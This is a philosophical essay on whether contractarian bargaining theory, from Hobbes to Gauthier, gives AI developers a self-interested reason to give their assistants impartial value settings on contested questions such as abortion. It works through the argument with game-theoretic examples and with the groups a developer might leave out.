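# Contractarian bargaining as a self-interested reason for impartial AI values

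## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI developer is a company that trains AI systems and decides how they behave. A value setting is a developer's choice, made in training or in written rules, about how its system treats questions on which people's values differ. One example is how an assistant answers a user who asks whether abortion should be legal. Contractarianism is a tradition in moral philosophy that runs from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to David Gauthier in the twentieth. Contractarians hold that moral rules are terms that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. If they are right, a developer with no moral motive may still have a reason to choose settings that other people can accept.

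### Why some setting is unavoidable

An assistant asked about abortion can argue that it should be legal, argue that it shouldn't, lay out both positions, decline to answer, or guess the user's view and agree with it. Whichever it does, the developer has either chosen that response or let it happen.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its choice in the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company kept a strong default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and firms that build applications on the model can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks people want to hear.

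In the previous year's *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI applied this default to moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. It told the model to answer by giving laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. It made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that slavery is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, so the model probably still treats a question about abortion like the one about euthanasia.

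Presenting both sides also requires decisions. Someone has to decide that euthanasia is an open question and slavery a closed one, which views are significant enough to include, and how much space each gets. In 2025 OpenAI told its model to give views attention based on how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them. Another developer could give every view equal space. Staying silent is also a choice. OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is a form of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

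If a developer does not choose its model's values, the training data sets them. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) described a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini offered both left- and right-leaning ones. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 43 percent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made only left-leaning arguments, and the other 57 percent presented both sides. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says that it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one. A developer's stated intention does not guarantee how its model will behave, and OpenAI concedes that this is true of its own models and the Model Spec.

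For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. A political slant in an AI's answers would therefore reach people mostly through ordinary requests for information, such as where a candidate stands, and would be harder to notice there.

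### Moral anti-realism

Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, want or agree to. A moral realist, who believes in such facts, can object that the stance on abortion a developer gives its AI gets them wrong, but an anti-realist cannot.

Suppose that the founders of an AI company hold firm views on abortion and train their assistant to argue for them. A critic calls this unfair. The founders, who are moral anti-realists, reply that the critic has reported an attitude, that they have a different one, and that no fact makes the critic's attitude better than theirs. Anti-realism therefore seems to leave a developer free to choose as it likes. It doesn't support neutrality either. The founders can give the same reply to some people who argue that a developer ought to treat all views equally if no view is correct, because that "ought" is also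 a moral claim.

Anti-realism is a stronger claim than the observation that people disagree. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models often operate where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A realist can accept that sentence, since people can fail to agree about a fact. A realist can also accept OpenAI's remark that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values, and its worry that it would be "adjudicating morality" if it trained models to pick which instructions to obey by its own view of the social good. OpenAI takes no position in that document on whether moral facts exist. Some of the ethicists who shape Claude's values may have taken one. Sibarium's (2026) article about them is headlined *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*.

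In a well-known paper that avoids the metaphysics, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the task was to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. His proposal gives a goal to developers who already want to be fair, but the founders in the example do not care about fairness, so they need a different kind of reason.

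### The contractarian argument

Contractarians look for that reason in what the founders already want. This is a prudential reason, meaning one that comes from the agent's own aims or interests. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to keep customers has a prudential reason not to insult them, whatever the truth about morality. Philosophers dispute, however, whether an anti-realist can keep prudential reasons while giving up moral ones. The contractarian argument tries to give AI developers a reason of this kind.

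1. The developer has aims.
2. It needs other people's cooperation to achieve them.
3. Other people cooperate only on terms that they can accept, and the value settings of its systems are among those terms.
4. So the developer has a prudential reason to offer value settings that they can accept.

The aims need not be selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the parties to a contract may care about the impartial good as they see it. They need only reason from their own concerns, which differ. A company that wants only to cure diseases still needs customers, staff, electricity and permission to operate.

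The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1988 that people need to cooperate because they are vulnerable to harm from one another and can all gain by working together. Similarly, a developer has reason to fear lawsuits, hostile laws and boycotts, and it gains from users who trust its product. In its 2025 rules for model behaviour, OpenAI listed three goals, one of which was to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. That is a prudential reason, but OpenAI did not base the objectivity default on it. It based the default on the view that an assistant should help humanity and not shape it.

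A party to a bargain accepts terms when they leave it better off than the no-agreement point, which is what each party gets if the bargain fails. A party can therefore accept terms without approving of them. For example, a user who dislikes an assistant's slant on abortion may keep using the assistant because every alternative is worse. The developer then has a reason to offer that user something, but perhaps not much.

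Sceptics have also asked how an agreement that nobody has made can give anyone a reason. David Hume objected that the consent of ancestors does not bind their descendants, and Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's defence is that the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires. The objection is weaker against the developer's case than against most, because part of the bargaining is real: the developer's users and regulators can withdraw.

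### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism and contractualism both use the idea of agreement. Contractualism, the view from Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, holds that moral rules must be justifiable to each person as an equal. It starts with a moral commitment, because the parties already accept that they owe one another a justification. Contractarians instead try to derive moral rules from reasons that are not moral. They replace the question "why be moral?" with "why be rational?", which they think is easier to answer.

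Contractualists and contractarians disagree when a developer deals with someone who can neither help nor hurt it. A contractualist would say that the developer owes this person a setting it can justify to them. A contractarian can argue for such a setting only if it benefits the developer. Critics have long raised this problem on behalf of severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

Contractarianism is the weaker tool, but it works on more people, because contractualism gives no reason to founders who reject its opening commitment. Contractarians follow Hume's advice to design institutions as if every person were a knave, even though most are not. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a defensive reason for this, arguing that a few self-seekers can drive everyone else into self-seeking behaviour. This is a reasonable worry in an industry with several competing developers.

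According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract, some philosophers object that people who can rely on trust would find the arrangements of purely self-interested bargainers silly and inefficient. They also object that a self-interested agent who talks itself into good conduct does so for the wrong sort of reason. The first objection might persuade an anti-realist, since inefficient terms are bad for the developer too, but the second will not.

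### The prisoner's dilemma

Even when everyone would gain from an agreement, each party may gain more by breaking it while the others keep it. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem.

Suppose the staff of two developers, A and B, hold opposite views on abortion. The companies agree that their AI assistants will treat the subject neutrally. Each company then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to the agreement or quietly tilt its assistant towards its own side. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

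| | B stays neutral | B tilts |
|---|---|---|
| A stays neutral | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A tilts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays neutral, A gets 3 by staying neutral and 5 by tilting, because A's view then reaches the public unopposed. If B tilts, A gets 0 by staying neutral and 1 by tilting. A does better by tilting in either case. The same is true for B, so both tilt. Each then gets only 1, because two slanted assistants cancel out each other's influence and lose the public's trust. If both had kept the agreement to stay neutral, each would have got 3.

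Real developers may not face payoffs like these. If users notice a slanted assistant and leave it, tilting alone might bring A only 2 instead of 5. A then does best by staying neutral as long as it expects B to do the same. If it expects B to tilt, it still does better by tilting too (1 instead of 0), so even in this milder case each company needs confidence that the other will stay neutral. OpenAI relied on a related market pressure in 2025, when it gave application builders broad latitude and trusted that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive.

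Gauthier's answer to the dilemma was for people to become disposed to keep agreements with others who are disposed to do the same. Such people can earn one another's trust and gain what cheats miss out on. This can help a developer only if outsiders can tell whether it has that disposition.

### Two senses of "impartial"

An impartial value setting does not favour the developer's own contested views or interests over other people's. "Impartial" has two senses that are easily confused. Neutrality between views means that the assistant takes no side on contested questions. Equal weight for each person means that the developer counts everyone's interests equally when choosing the setting, whatever they believe and however little power they have.

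Neutrality and equal weight for each person conflict on slavery. A strictly neutral assistant would set out the case for and against it, but the case for slavery requires that some people's interests count for almost nothing. OpenAI abandons neutrality here through its exception for human rights. The conflict is subtler on abortion. If nine people in ten hold one view, a neutral assistant would still give both positions equal room. An assistant that gave each person equal weight might devote most of its answer to the majority's view, depending on how much the minority has at stake.

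A bargain may produce neither neutrality nor impartiality. Suppose that a government can shut the developer down and wants the assistant to argue against abortion, while users who object have no better assistant to switch to. It is then in the developer's interest to comply. The assistant takes a side, and the government counts for more than the users. The developer has protected itself by disadvantaging those users, even though it has not pushed its own opinion. Or suppose that the developer sells each side of the debate an assistant slanted its way. Every customer is content, but neither assistant is neutral, and people who cannot pay have no say.

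Rawls described the general danger as a principle of "to each according to his threat advantage". A contractarian can avoid it by requiring that the parties start as equals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism points out that if this requirement is itself a moral rule, the agreement is no longer the source of morality. Some contractarians answer that rationality alone supports a symmetrical starting point. Thrasher argued in 2014 that they are not entitled to that assumption, and Thoma defended assumptions of this kind in 2015. Gauthier gave a strategic argument that people will not reliably keep terms that grew out of coercion, so a party that wants a lasting agreement should want a starting point free of it. His rules for dividing the gains build on that claim.

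### The steps the argument must pass

The argument from "the developer needs cooperation" to "the developer has a reason to choose impartial settings" has several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

1. Identify whose agreement the developer needs, and whom it could ignore without loss.
2. Establish what the developer and each of those parties would get if they reached no agreement.
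3. Work out which terms they would settle on from that starting point, and whether those terms are impartial in either sense.
4. Check that the developer would keep the terms when breaking them would pay.
5. Repeat the calculation for a developer that AI has made much stronger, and that may need other people less.
6. If the reason disappears at that point, ask whether the developer would do better to bind itself early, before anyone knows which company will come out ahead.

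## Listing who has to agree and who can be ignored

A developer that needs other people's cooperation has to work out whose cooperation it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism, a party to the contract must be able to add to what everyone produces together, or at least threaten to destabilize it. This is because everyone already in the agreement has to gain from letting the newcomer in.

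Let *b* be the benefit that a group brings the developer, *h* the harm it would do if the developer ignored it, and *c* the least the developer must give up for the group to agree. The developer gains by including the group if *b* + *h* is greater than *c*.

Suppose some free users dislike how an assistant talks about abortion. In invented units, they bring the developer 4 a year through advertising and later subscriptions, and they could do 3 of damage with a public campaign. A setting they could accept would cost the developer 5. Since 4 + 3 is more than 5, the developer should include them. If they are too scattered to run a campaign, the developer would lose only 4 when they left, so it does better to let them go. How much they dislike the assistant's current answers matters only if it changes what they do.

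### The developer's counterparties

| Party | What it can offer | What it can withhold or threaten | What weakens its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | Revenue | Cancelling, moving to a rival | The cost of switching; other priorities |
| Free users | An audience, future subscribers | Leaving, complaining in public | One departure costs the developer almost nothing |
| Staff | Scarce skills | Resigning, joining a rival, speaking to the press | Many are replaceable |
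| Investors | Capital | Refusing more money, replacing managers | They mostly want a return |
| Rival developers | Shared standards, mutual restraint | Taking customers, slanting their own assistants | They may profit from the developer's mistakes |
| Governments | Permits, contracts, legal protection | Fines, bans, cancelled contracts | Courts; the size of the country's market |
| People who never use the product | Votes, public tolerance | Lawsuits, protests, pressure on lawmakers | Many do not know that the product affects them |

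A company that supplies a tenth of the developer's revenue has far more leverage than any single subscriber, but it may not want to use that leverage to influence how the model answers questions about abortion. A bank that uses a model to process invoices will bargain over price and reliability, and has no reason to give up part of a discount for a fairer answer to a question its staff never ask. A party can therefore be very important to the developer but have no effect on a particular value setting.

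Free users have bargaining power as a group but little individually. They also can't object to a slant unless they notice it, and they may not notice one in answers to ordinary requests for information. The developer therefore has less reason to be fair when users are easy to mislead.

Staff have more leverage the harder they are to replace, so their leverage could shrink as AI takes over more of their work. They also have their own opinions, so a developer that gives way to its engineers on abortion may end up with a less impartial setting than its founders would have picked.

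Investors mostly relay pressure from other groups. If a fund demands a neutral assistant because it fears a boycott, the leverage comes from the people who would boycott. A developer that counted the fund and the boycotters separately would count the same threat twice.

Rival developers can join an agreement to stay neutral, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. They also give users an alternative, but a user's threat to leave isn't credible if every rival has the same slant.

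A government usually has more leverage than any other single party, and it can give some to people who have none in the market. Someone who has never used the app can still vote for a politician who promises to regulate it.

That helps only some of the people who never use the product. Suppose an employer screens CVs with an assistant that marks an applicant down for a gap in employment. She can sue or complain if she finds out and lives somewhere with a law against it. An applicant in a country whose market the developer is willing to abandon has much less bargaining power.

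### People too weak to make trouble

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume applied this reasoning to an imagined species of rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist them or retaliate, however badly provoked. He concluded that the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing without our permission. He thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that nobody with such complete power would find them useful.

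*Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures are intelligent enough to understand orders and resent their position, yet they are neither parties to the rules of justice nor beneficiaries of them. A being could in principle be a beneficiary without being a party, as a child is when its parents sign a lease. Much of the later debate is about whether contractarians can give the weak that kind of protection.

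Hume said that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were in the same position, and that Europeans had thrown off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity". In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men were strong enough to keep this up if they stayed united, but women were commonly able to "break the confederacy". Non-paying users are in a similar position when one developer breaks with the others and offers them a fairer assistant.

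His colonial example counts against his own reassurance. Humanity is supposed to protect those whom justice leaves out, but in that example it failed at the same time as justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains why humanity is unreliable. In Hume's sense, it extends to every being whose suffering we can share, but people seldom act on it outside their own circle. A distant or vague victim moves them less, and they assume that someone closer will help. Hume treated acts of kindness as admirable but not required, apart from a few duties such as those of parents to children. An engineer may feel sorry for the rejected job applicant abroad and still spend the week on a paying customer's complaint.

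A thought experiment aimed at Gauthier shows that even people who can contribute are not safe. Two men, Big and Little, can each make one happy day for himself or two for the other. If each works for the other, both get two days instead of one, so Little has something to offer. But Big can get three happy days by burning Little alive, and he cares only about himself, so he does. If Little could give him only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little could give him nothing, Big would burn him for anything above the one day he can make alone.

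Gauthier's rule against improving one's starting position by worsening another's does not help Little, because it binds only people who intend to cooperate with each other. Repeating the choice helps Little a bit. Over ten rounds, Big gets 20 days by cooperating throughout, but only 12 by burning Little at the start and then working alone (3 + 9). However, he gets the most, 21 days, by cooperating for nine rounds and burning Little in the tenth.

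A developer is in Big's position whenever it can gain more by mistreating a group than by working with it. Suppose a group of users is worth 2 to the developer, and an advertiser will pay 3 for an assistant slanted against them. The developer gains more by accepting the advertiser's offer, so the users lose out even though they pass the contribution test.

### Who gets left out

The groups that come up most often in this debate are people with severe intellectual disabilities, animals and future generations. The values a developer gives an AI assistant affect all three, because they shape its answer when a couple asks whether to end a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis, when a farmer asks how closely he can pack his hens, or when a student asks how much weight to give people who will live in 2150.

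Women and racial minorities were long excluded on the basis of false claims about their abilities, and evidence can correct these. Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, points out that evidence may not help people with severe intellectual disabilities, some of whom do lack the abilities needed to bargain. On his reading, Gauthier put them outside morality. The general complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism calls the impartiality objection, is that we owe certain duties to all human beings whatever their powers, and contractarians cannot explain why. Removing the effects of past domination would not fix this, since people would still differ in natural talent and the stronger could dominate again.

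The insiders may even benefit from keeping others out. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had made an actual, often unspoken, agreement to dominate everyone else, and Carole Pateman had made a parallel argument about men and women. A contractarian can answer that such agreements are irrational because they give up the gains from cooperating with people who can reciprocate. That answer is fair when cooperation would bring more than exploitation, but Little could reciprocate too, and Big still did better by burning him.

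### Insurance and trust

The philosopher Lawrence Becker tried to show that even selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that his "tough crowd" of hard bargainers would recognise that they and the people they love are vulnerable and likely to need help at some point. Many disabled people already contribute, or could with accommodation or rehabilitation, so society gains by paying for that support. For those who cannot contribute, Becker proposed a mutual insurance scheme that would guarantee anyone a dignified standard of care.

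Healthy people who bargain out of self-interest have a reason to leave out those who are already ill. Suppose 10 of 100 people need care costing 50 a year each, and each of the other 90 has a 2 percent chance of needing the same care. The expected total cost is 590 a year (500 for the 10 and 90 for the rest), so an equal premium would be 5.90. If the 90 insure only one another, they pay 1 each, and they will choose that scheme if they know their own health. They would accept equal premiums only if they had to agree before knowing who was ill, and it is hard to see how a contractarian could justify requiring that.

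The protection might also be rather limited. Becker wanted health to include the psychological capacities a person needs to act as a rational agent, but the tough crowd may care only about physical survival and comfort.

An impartial value setting can work as this kind of insurance. Founders whose views are popular today may belong to a despised minority in ten years. They will benefit if AI companies are by then in the habit of not campaigning against minorities, so they have some reason to show restraint now. They also have a reason to care how assistants talk about people with dementia, since they may get it. This reason covers only misfortunes that could still happen to the founders or to people they love, so it doesn't extend to animals such as hens. A founder whose daughter has a severe intellectual disability will want an assistant that speaks of such people with respect, but a founder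 with no such relative might not bother.

Silvers and Francis (2005) gave a more ambitious reply in *Justice through Trust*, arguing that the social contract is less like a bargaining session than a long project of building trust. Bargaining requires sophisticated reasoning and something to trade, but small children and most people with reduced cognitive capacities can trust others and notice when others let them down. They can also contribute to cooperation. People cooperate more readily when they believe that others will be fair, and one good way to judge this is to watch how others treat someone who can neither reward nor punish them.

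Silvers and Francis give the example of the sheltered workshop, a separate workplace where disabled people did work such as making brooms for much less than the usual wage. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, argued that these workshops took advantage of disabled workers and eroded trust in the country's democratic principles. Silvers and Francis apply similar reasoning to animals, since a man who whips his starving carthorse seems like someone to avoid doing business with.

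For a developer, this would mean that customers judge it partly by how its assistant treats people who aren't customers. If an assistant gives contemptuous answers about people with Down's syndrome, a healthy customer may conclude that the company will treat him the same way once he is no longer useful to it. Or he may conclude that the company treats only non-customers this way. The argument works only if enough customers see the answers and draw the first conclusion.

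Beaudry contrasts a severely disabled woman's trust that her caregiver has her interests at heart with the trust between business partners, who may need only to predict each other's behaviour. In this thin sense, one can "trust" that somebody will take a purse left on a busy metro platform. A company that reliably serves paying customers and ignores everyone else is also trustworthy in this sense, and perhaps commerce needs no more. Beaudry also objects to any argument that values disabled people for a side benefit, because society could drop them if it found the benefit elsewhere. For example, a developer that could win the same confidence by hiring an auditor would no longer need to treat disabled people well.

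Trust also protects some animals better than others. Silvers and Francis hold that humans owe trustworthiness only to animals in a position to trust them, which makes pets the clearest case. They leave open whether humans may eat animals such as the farmer's hens, because people disagree about whether killing animals for food damages trust between humans.

### Protection at someone else's request

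A person with no leverage may have a friend who can use theirs to bargain for that person's protection. Andrew Cohen used this idea to bring animals into the contract. In his example, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she gives moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob, even though the dog never bargained.

This reply holds even if the developer neither cares about animals nor expects to need their help. A university that buys thousands of subscriptions could refuse to renew them until the assistant stops dismissing the suffering of hens. Engineers with disabled children could threaten to resign over the assistant's answers about disability. In the notation used earlier, the university and the engineers already have a large enough *b* and *h* to count, and they have made protection for someone else a condition of their cooperation.

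They pay for it, though. If the university could have got a 10 percent discount but settles for 7 percent plus a better setting, it has given up 3 percent of the price for the hens. Susan Dimock warned that people can exploit bargainers who care about others. She thought women were especially at risk, because most cultures train them to put others' well-being first. A developer could similarly exploit employees who will accept lower pay at a company that treats the weak decently.

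Gauthier assumed that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, which removes that danger but also removes Rosko's protection. Donald Hubin objected that real people have such concerns and so will not keep a bargain that ignores those concerns. Hubin's point seems stronger for predicting what a developer will face, since employees and customers bring all their preferences to the bargain.

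Protection of this kind also depends on what the powerful happen to like. Julia Tanner objected to Cohen that people might protect only certain kinds of animals, and only when doing so didn't conflict with their own interests. Dogs would probably get more protection than hens. Among humans, people with a disability that affects the families of senior engineers would get more protection than people with one found mainly among the poor.

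If one large customer can demand respect for a minority, another that dislikes the minority can demand contempt for it, and the developer has the same sort of reason to agree. A minority with no leverage of its own is therefore safe only while its supporters have more leverage than its opponents. Rawls and Gauthier both tried to exclude envy and spite from the bargain by calling them irrational, on the ground that they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such emotions are common, so a theory that excludes them applies to far fewer people.

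Future generations depend on advocates more than anyone else does. They cannot buy a subscription, sue or vote, and people who do not exist yet cannot trust anyone. Everyone taking part in the bargain knows they do not belong to a future generation, so nobody needs to insure themselves against that possibility. Only living people can speak for future generations, and parents who worry about their grandchildren may not think much about the twenty-third century. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that ordinary people make moral judgments about future generations and animals that a contractualist theory of moral thinking cannot easily explain. If he is right, many people already care about those who will never take part in the bargain. A developer that does not share this concern has a prudential reason to act on it only when those people are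 willing to use their own leverage. Any proposal that the developer should count all of humanity needs a further argument.

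## Setting what happens if no agreement is reached

The terms of a bargain depend largely on the no-agreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. Suppose a developer and its users can produce 10 units of value together, and assume for now that they split the gains from agreeing equally. If each would get nothing without a deal, each ends up with 5. If the developer would get 6 anyway and the users nothing, agreement adds only 4, so the developer ends up with 8 and the users with 2. The developer might take its larger share by charging a higher price or by making the assistant argue for its founders' view on abortion.

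Let *T* be the total they can produce together, *d* what the developer gets without an agreement, and *u* what the users get without one. Under an equal split of the gains, the developer receives (*T* + *d* − *u*)/2, so it can do better by improving its own fallback or by making the users' fallback worse. If it could lower *u* to −4, say by threatening to publish the users' private conversations, it would receive (10 + 6 + 4)/2 = 10. The users would get 0 and still accept, because 0 is better than −4.

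An even-handed procedure does not correct an unjust starting position. As Chiotis (2012) points out in *Morals by Convention*, the injustice carries through to the outcome. Contractarians therefore have to decide which starting position counts, and Hobbes, Buchanan and Gauthier each chose a different one.

### Hobbes's war among equals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described how people would live with no power strong enough to keep them all in awe. He argued that although some people are stronger or cleverer than others, the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they are equally hopeful of getting what they want, and two people who want something that only one can have become enemies. Each has a reason to strike first. People also fight over their reputations.

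Hobbes called this condition war, by which he meant a known readiness to fight that may last for years without a battle. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Nothing is unjust, because there is no law. People own things only as long as they can hold on to them.

Since nobody can expect to win, everyone has a reason to accept the same terms. Hobbes's rule was that each person should give up the right to take everything, if others do too, and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. A developer that followed this rule would let its assistant campaign on abortion only as far as it would accept a rival's assistant campaigning for the other side.

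The rule appeals to a self-interested developer only if the developer is as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals. It is somewhat vulnerable, since an employee can leak its documents or steal its model, and users, rivals and voters can combine to get a law passed against it. But Hobbes noted that kings, though they face each other like gladiators with weapons drawn, avoid the misery of war between individuals because their subjects go on working. A large developer is more like one of these kings than a lone individual, since it can do without the agreement of much of the public for years and only opponents who can unite are its equals.

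### Buchanan's natural distribution

The economist James Buchanan (1975), in *Constitutional Contract*, tried not to assume that people are equal, because a theory that needs this assumption is easy to refute if they turn out not to be. He imagined two people on an island who differ in their tastes, abilities and surroundings. At first they leave each other alone. One puts in six units of effort and gets ten units of bananas, while the other puts in five and gets twelve.

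This peace does not last, because each person can gain by raiding the other's stores. Both put more effort into raiding and guarding until neither can do better by changing what he does. Buchanan used Winston Bush's term "natural distribution" for what each person would hold at that point.

Both islanders would now gain by fighting less, so their first agreement is to partly disarm. Its terms depend on their strength. Buchanan accepted that if one of them can seize nearly everything the other produces, the agreement might resemble a slave contract, in which the weaker works for the stronger in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

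The natural distribution can also help the poor. Suppose A can produce 20 and B only 4, but B can instead stop producing and steal 7 from A, leaving A with 13. B will refuse a rule that each keeps what he makes, because he would fall from 7 to 4. If A first gives B 4 and each then keeps what he makes, A has 16 and B has 8, so both have more than they did when B stole. Authors whose books a developer used for training might be in B's position. They earn far less than the developer, but if they can tie it up in court for years, the developer may gain by paying them to stop, whatever the merits of their claim.

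Buchanan gave no special standing to the rule that people keep what they make, although he thought they may agree on it because it is simple and obvious. He held that nobody can negotiate until the natural distribution has emerged, because people do not yet know what they would be giving up. For the same reason, a developer and a publisher who each expect to win in court will find it hard to settle. Since the terms of an agreement reflect relative strength, he expected people to renegotiate when their strength changed.

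### Masters and slaves

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected the natural distribution as a starting point. He argued against it with a story about a society of masters and slaves, which Saar (2021) retells in *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights*. Forcing the slaves to work is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. The masters realise that both groups would be better off if the slaves served voluntarily, so they propose to abolish slavery on that condition.

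An example with invented numbers shows why the offer looks good. The slaves produce 12 and keep 2, but they lose 3 from the beatings, so they end up at −1. The masters take the other 10 and spend 4 on overseers, which leaves them with 6. Under the new agreement there are no beatings or overseers, the masters get 8, and the former slaves get 4.

Gauthier thought the former slaves would not keep this agreement. They accepted 4 only because they were coerced. Now that the coercion has stopped, people who produce 12 have no reason to hand over 8.

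Buchanan replied in 1988 that the former slaves do have a reason to keep the agreement, because the masters could return to the old arrangement. According to Saar, Gilbert Harman made a similar point. Their reply succeeds if the masters can easily go back to using force. If the masters have dismissed the overseers and the former slaves have armed themselves, the masters can't credibly threaten to do so. But if keeping some overseers on standby lowers the masters' payoff by 1, they still get 7, which is more than the 6 they got from slavery. Gauthier's prediction is therefore most likely to hold when the power to coerce fades after the agreement. A developer that won its terms by threatening to publish users' conversations may keep that power, because it still has the conversations afterwards.

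Gauthier also argued that it is unwise to be the kind of person who keeps such agreements, because this encourages others to coerce first and bargain later. He called a person broadly compliant if they will cooperate on any terms that are better than no cooperation. A narrowly compliant person insists on terms that are at least close to fair. Users who will accept any assistant that is better than none are broadly compliant, so a developer can slant its assistant until it is barely worth using. Users who would leave over an unfair slant can get better terms only if there are enough of them.

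Gauthier thought that narrow compliance was the only one of these dispositions that everyone could rationally adopt. If some people are broadly compliant, others do better by holding out for more. Demanding more than a fair share doesn't work for everyone either, since it succeeds only when somebody else will accept less. Gauthier assumed that people are equally rational, so a disposition is rational for one person only if it is rational for all. Harman criticised that assumption. A developer that can hold out longer than its users may see no reason to adopt the same disposition as they do.

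### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier replaced the natural distribution with a starting point that excludes gains made at other people's expense. John Locke had allowed people to take unowned land if they left "enough and as good" for others, and Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier thought an absolute ban was too strict, since sometimes the only way to avoid a loss is to impose one on someone else. His version, the Lockean proviso, prohibits people from improving their situation through interaction that worsens another person's.

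Gauthier measured whether a party is better or worse off against how it would fare if the other party were absent. A developer breaks the proviso if it is better off than it would be if a person did not exist, and its dealings with her leave her worse off than she would be if the developer did not exist. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, stresses that this distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. A developer that declines to offer its assistant in a poor country has failed to improve the lives of people there, which the proviso allows. If it collects their medical records and sells the records to insurers who then refuse those people cover, it has made them worse off for its own gain.

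Gauthier used this test to derive rights. A person has a right to do something if doing it does not break the proviso and interfering with it would. He argued that this gives people rights over their own bodies, over the gains from their labour, and over objects whose private ownership benefits everyone. These rights don't make people equal, because each person can use their own powers when nobody else is around and so keeps whatever advantage those powers give them.

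The test may also miss some clear cases of coercion. Saar reports that James Fishkin made this criticism in 1988 and argued on that basis that the proviso does not provide an acceptable starting point for bargaining.

### Threats

The natural distribution includes harm that people do because they gain from it. The economist John Harsanyi went further and started from the threat point, the outcome if each party carries out the threat that most improves its bargaining position, even if doing so would hurt that party. Gauthier rejected this starting point too.

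One of his reasons was that people would not carry out such threats. Suppose a developer tells a newspaper that its assistant will call the paper unreliable unless the paper stops criticising the company. If the developer carried out the threat, the newspaper would lose 6 and the developer would lose 1 from reduced trust. If the newspaper refuses, the developer gains nothing by going ahead, so a newspaper that understands this can ignore the threat.

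This is an odd argument for Gauthier to make, because he holds that people can bind themselves to keep agreements. If they can, they could presumably also bind themselves to carry out threats. For example, a developer might publish a policy of retaliating against every critic and follow it even at a loss, so that later critics believe the threat.

Gauthier's other reason was that carrying out a threat harms both the person who made it and the victim, so rational people would do better to agree in advance not to make threats. This is more convincing, but it depends on what they know when they agree. Two developers of similar size might welcome a ban because either could be the victim, but a developer that expects to make many threats and receive few would lose from it. Gauthier did not work out which of these positions people should reason from. Even a ban that everyone accepted would fall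 short of the full proviso, since it would not cover harm that directly benefits whoever causes it.

### Big and Little on an island

A variant of one of Gauthier's examples raises further difficulties. Big and Little, from the earlier thought experiment, are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. Big is stronger and takes all of it. He then beats Little until Little grows a garden worth 5, which Big also takes. Both would be better off if Little worked voluntarily and Big stopped beating him.

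To see what the proviso changes, suppose that the effort of beating Little reduces Big's total by 1, that the beatings leave Little at −1, and that Little would grow 7 if he worked willingly. Big now has 14. Together they could have 17, which is 4 more than they have now. If they split that gain equally, Big ends up with 16 and Little with 1.

Gauthier would tell Little to reject this and bargain from a starting point without the beatings. Big would then start with the 10 units of fruit and Little with nothing. Splitting the 7 units from the garden equally would leave Big with 13.5 and Little with 3.5. The proviso does not require Big to share the fruit, even though taking it leaves Little with nothing, because Big would have had all 10 units if Little had never been there.

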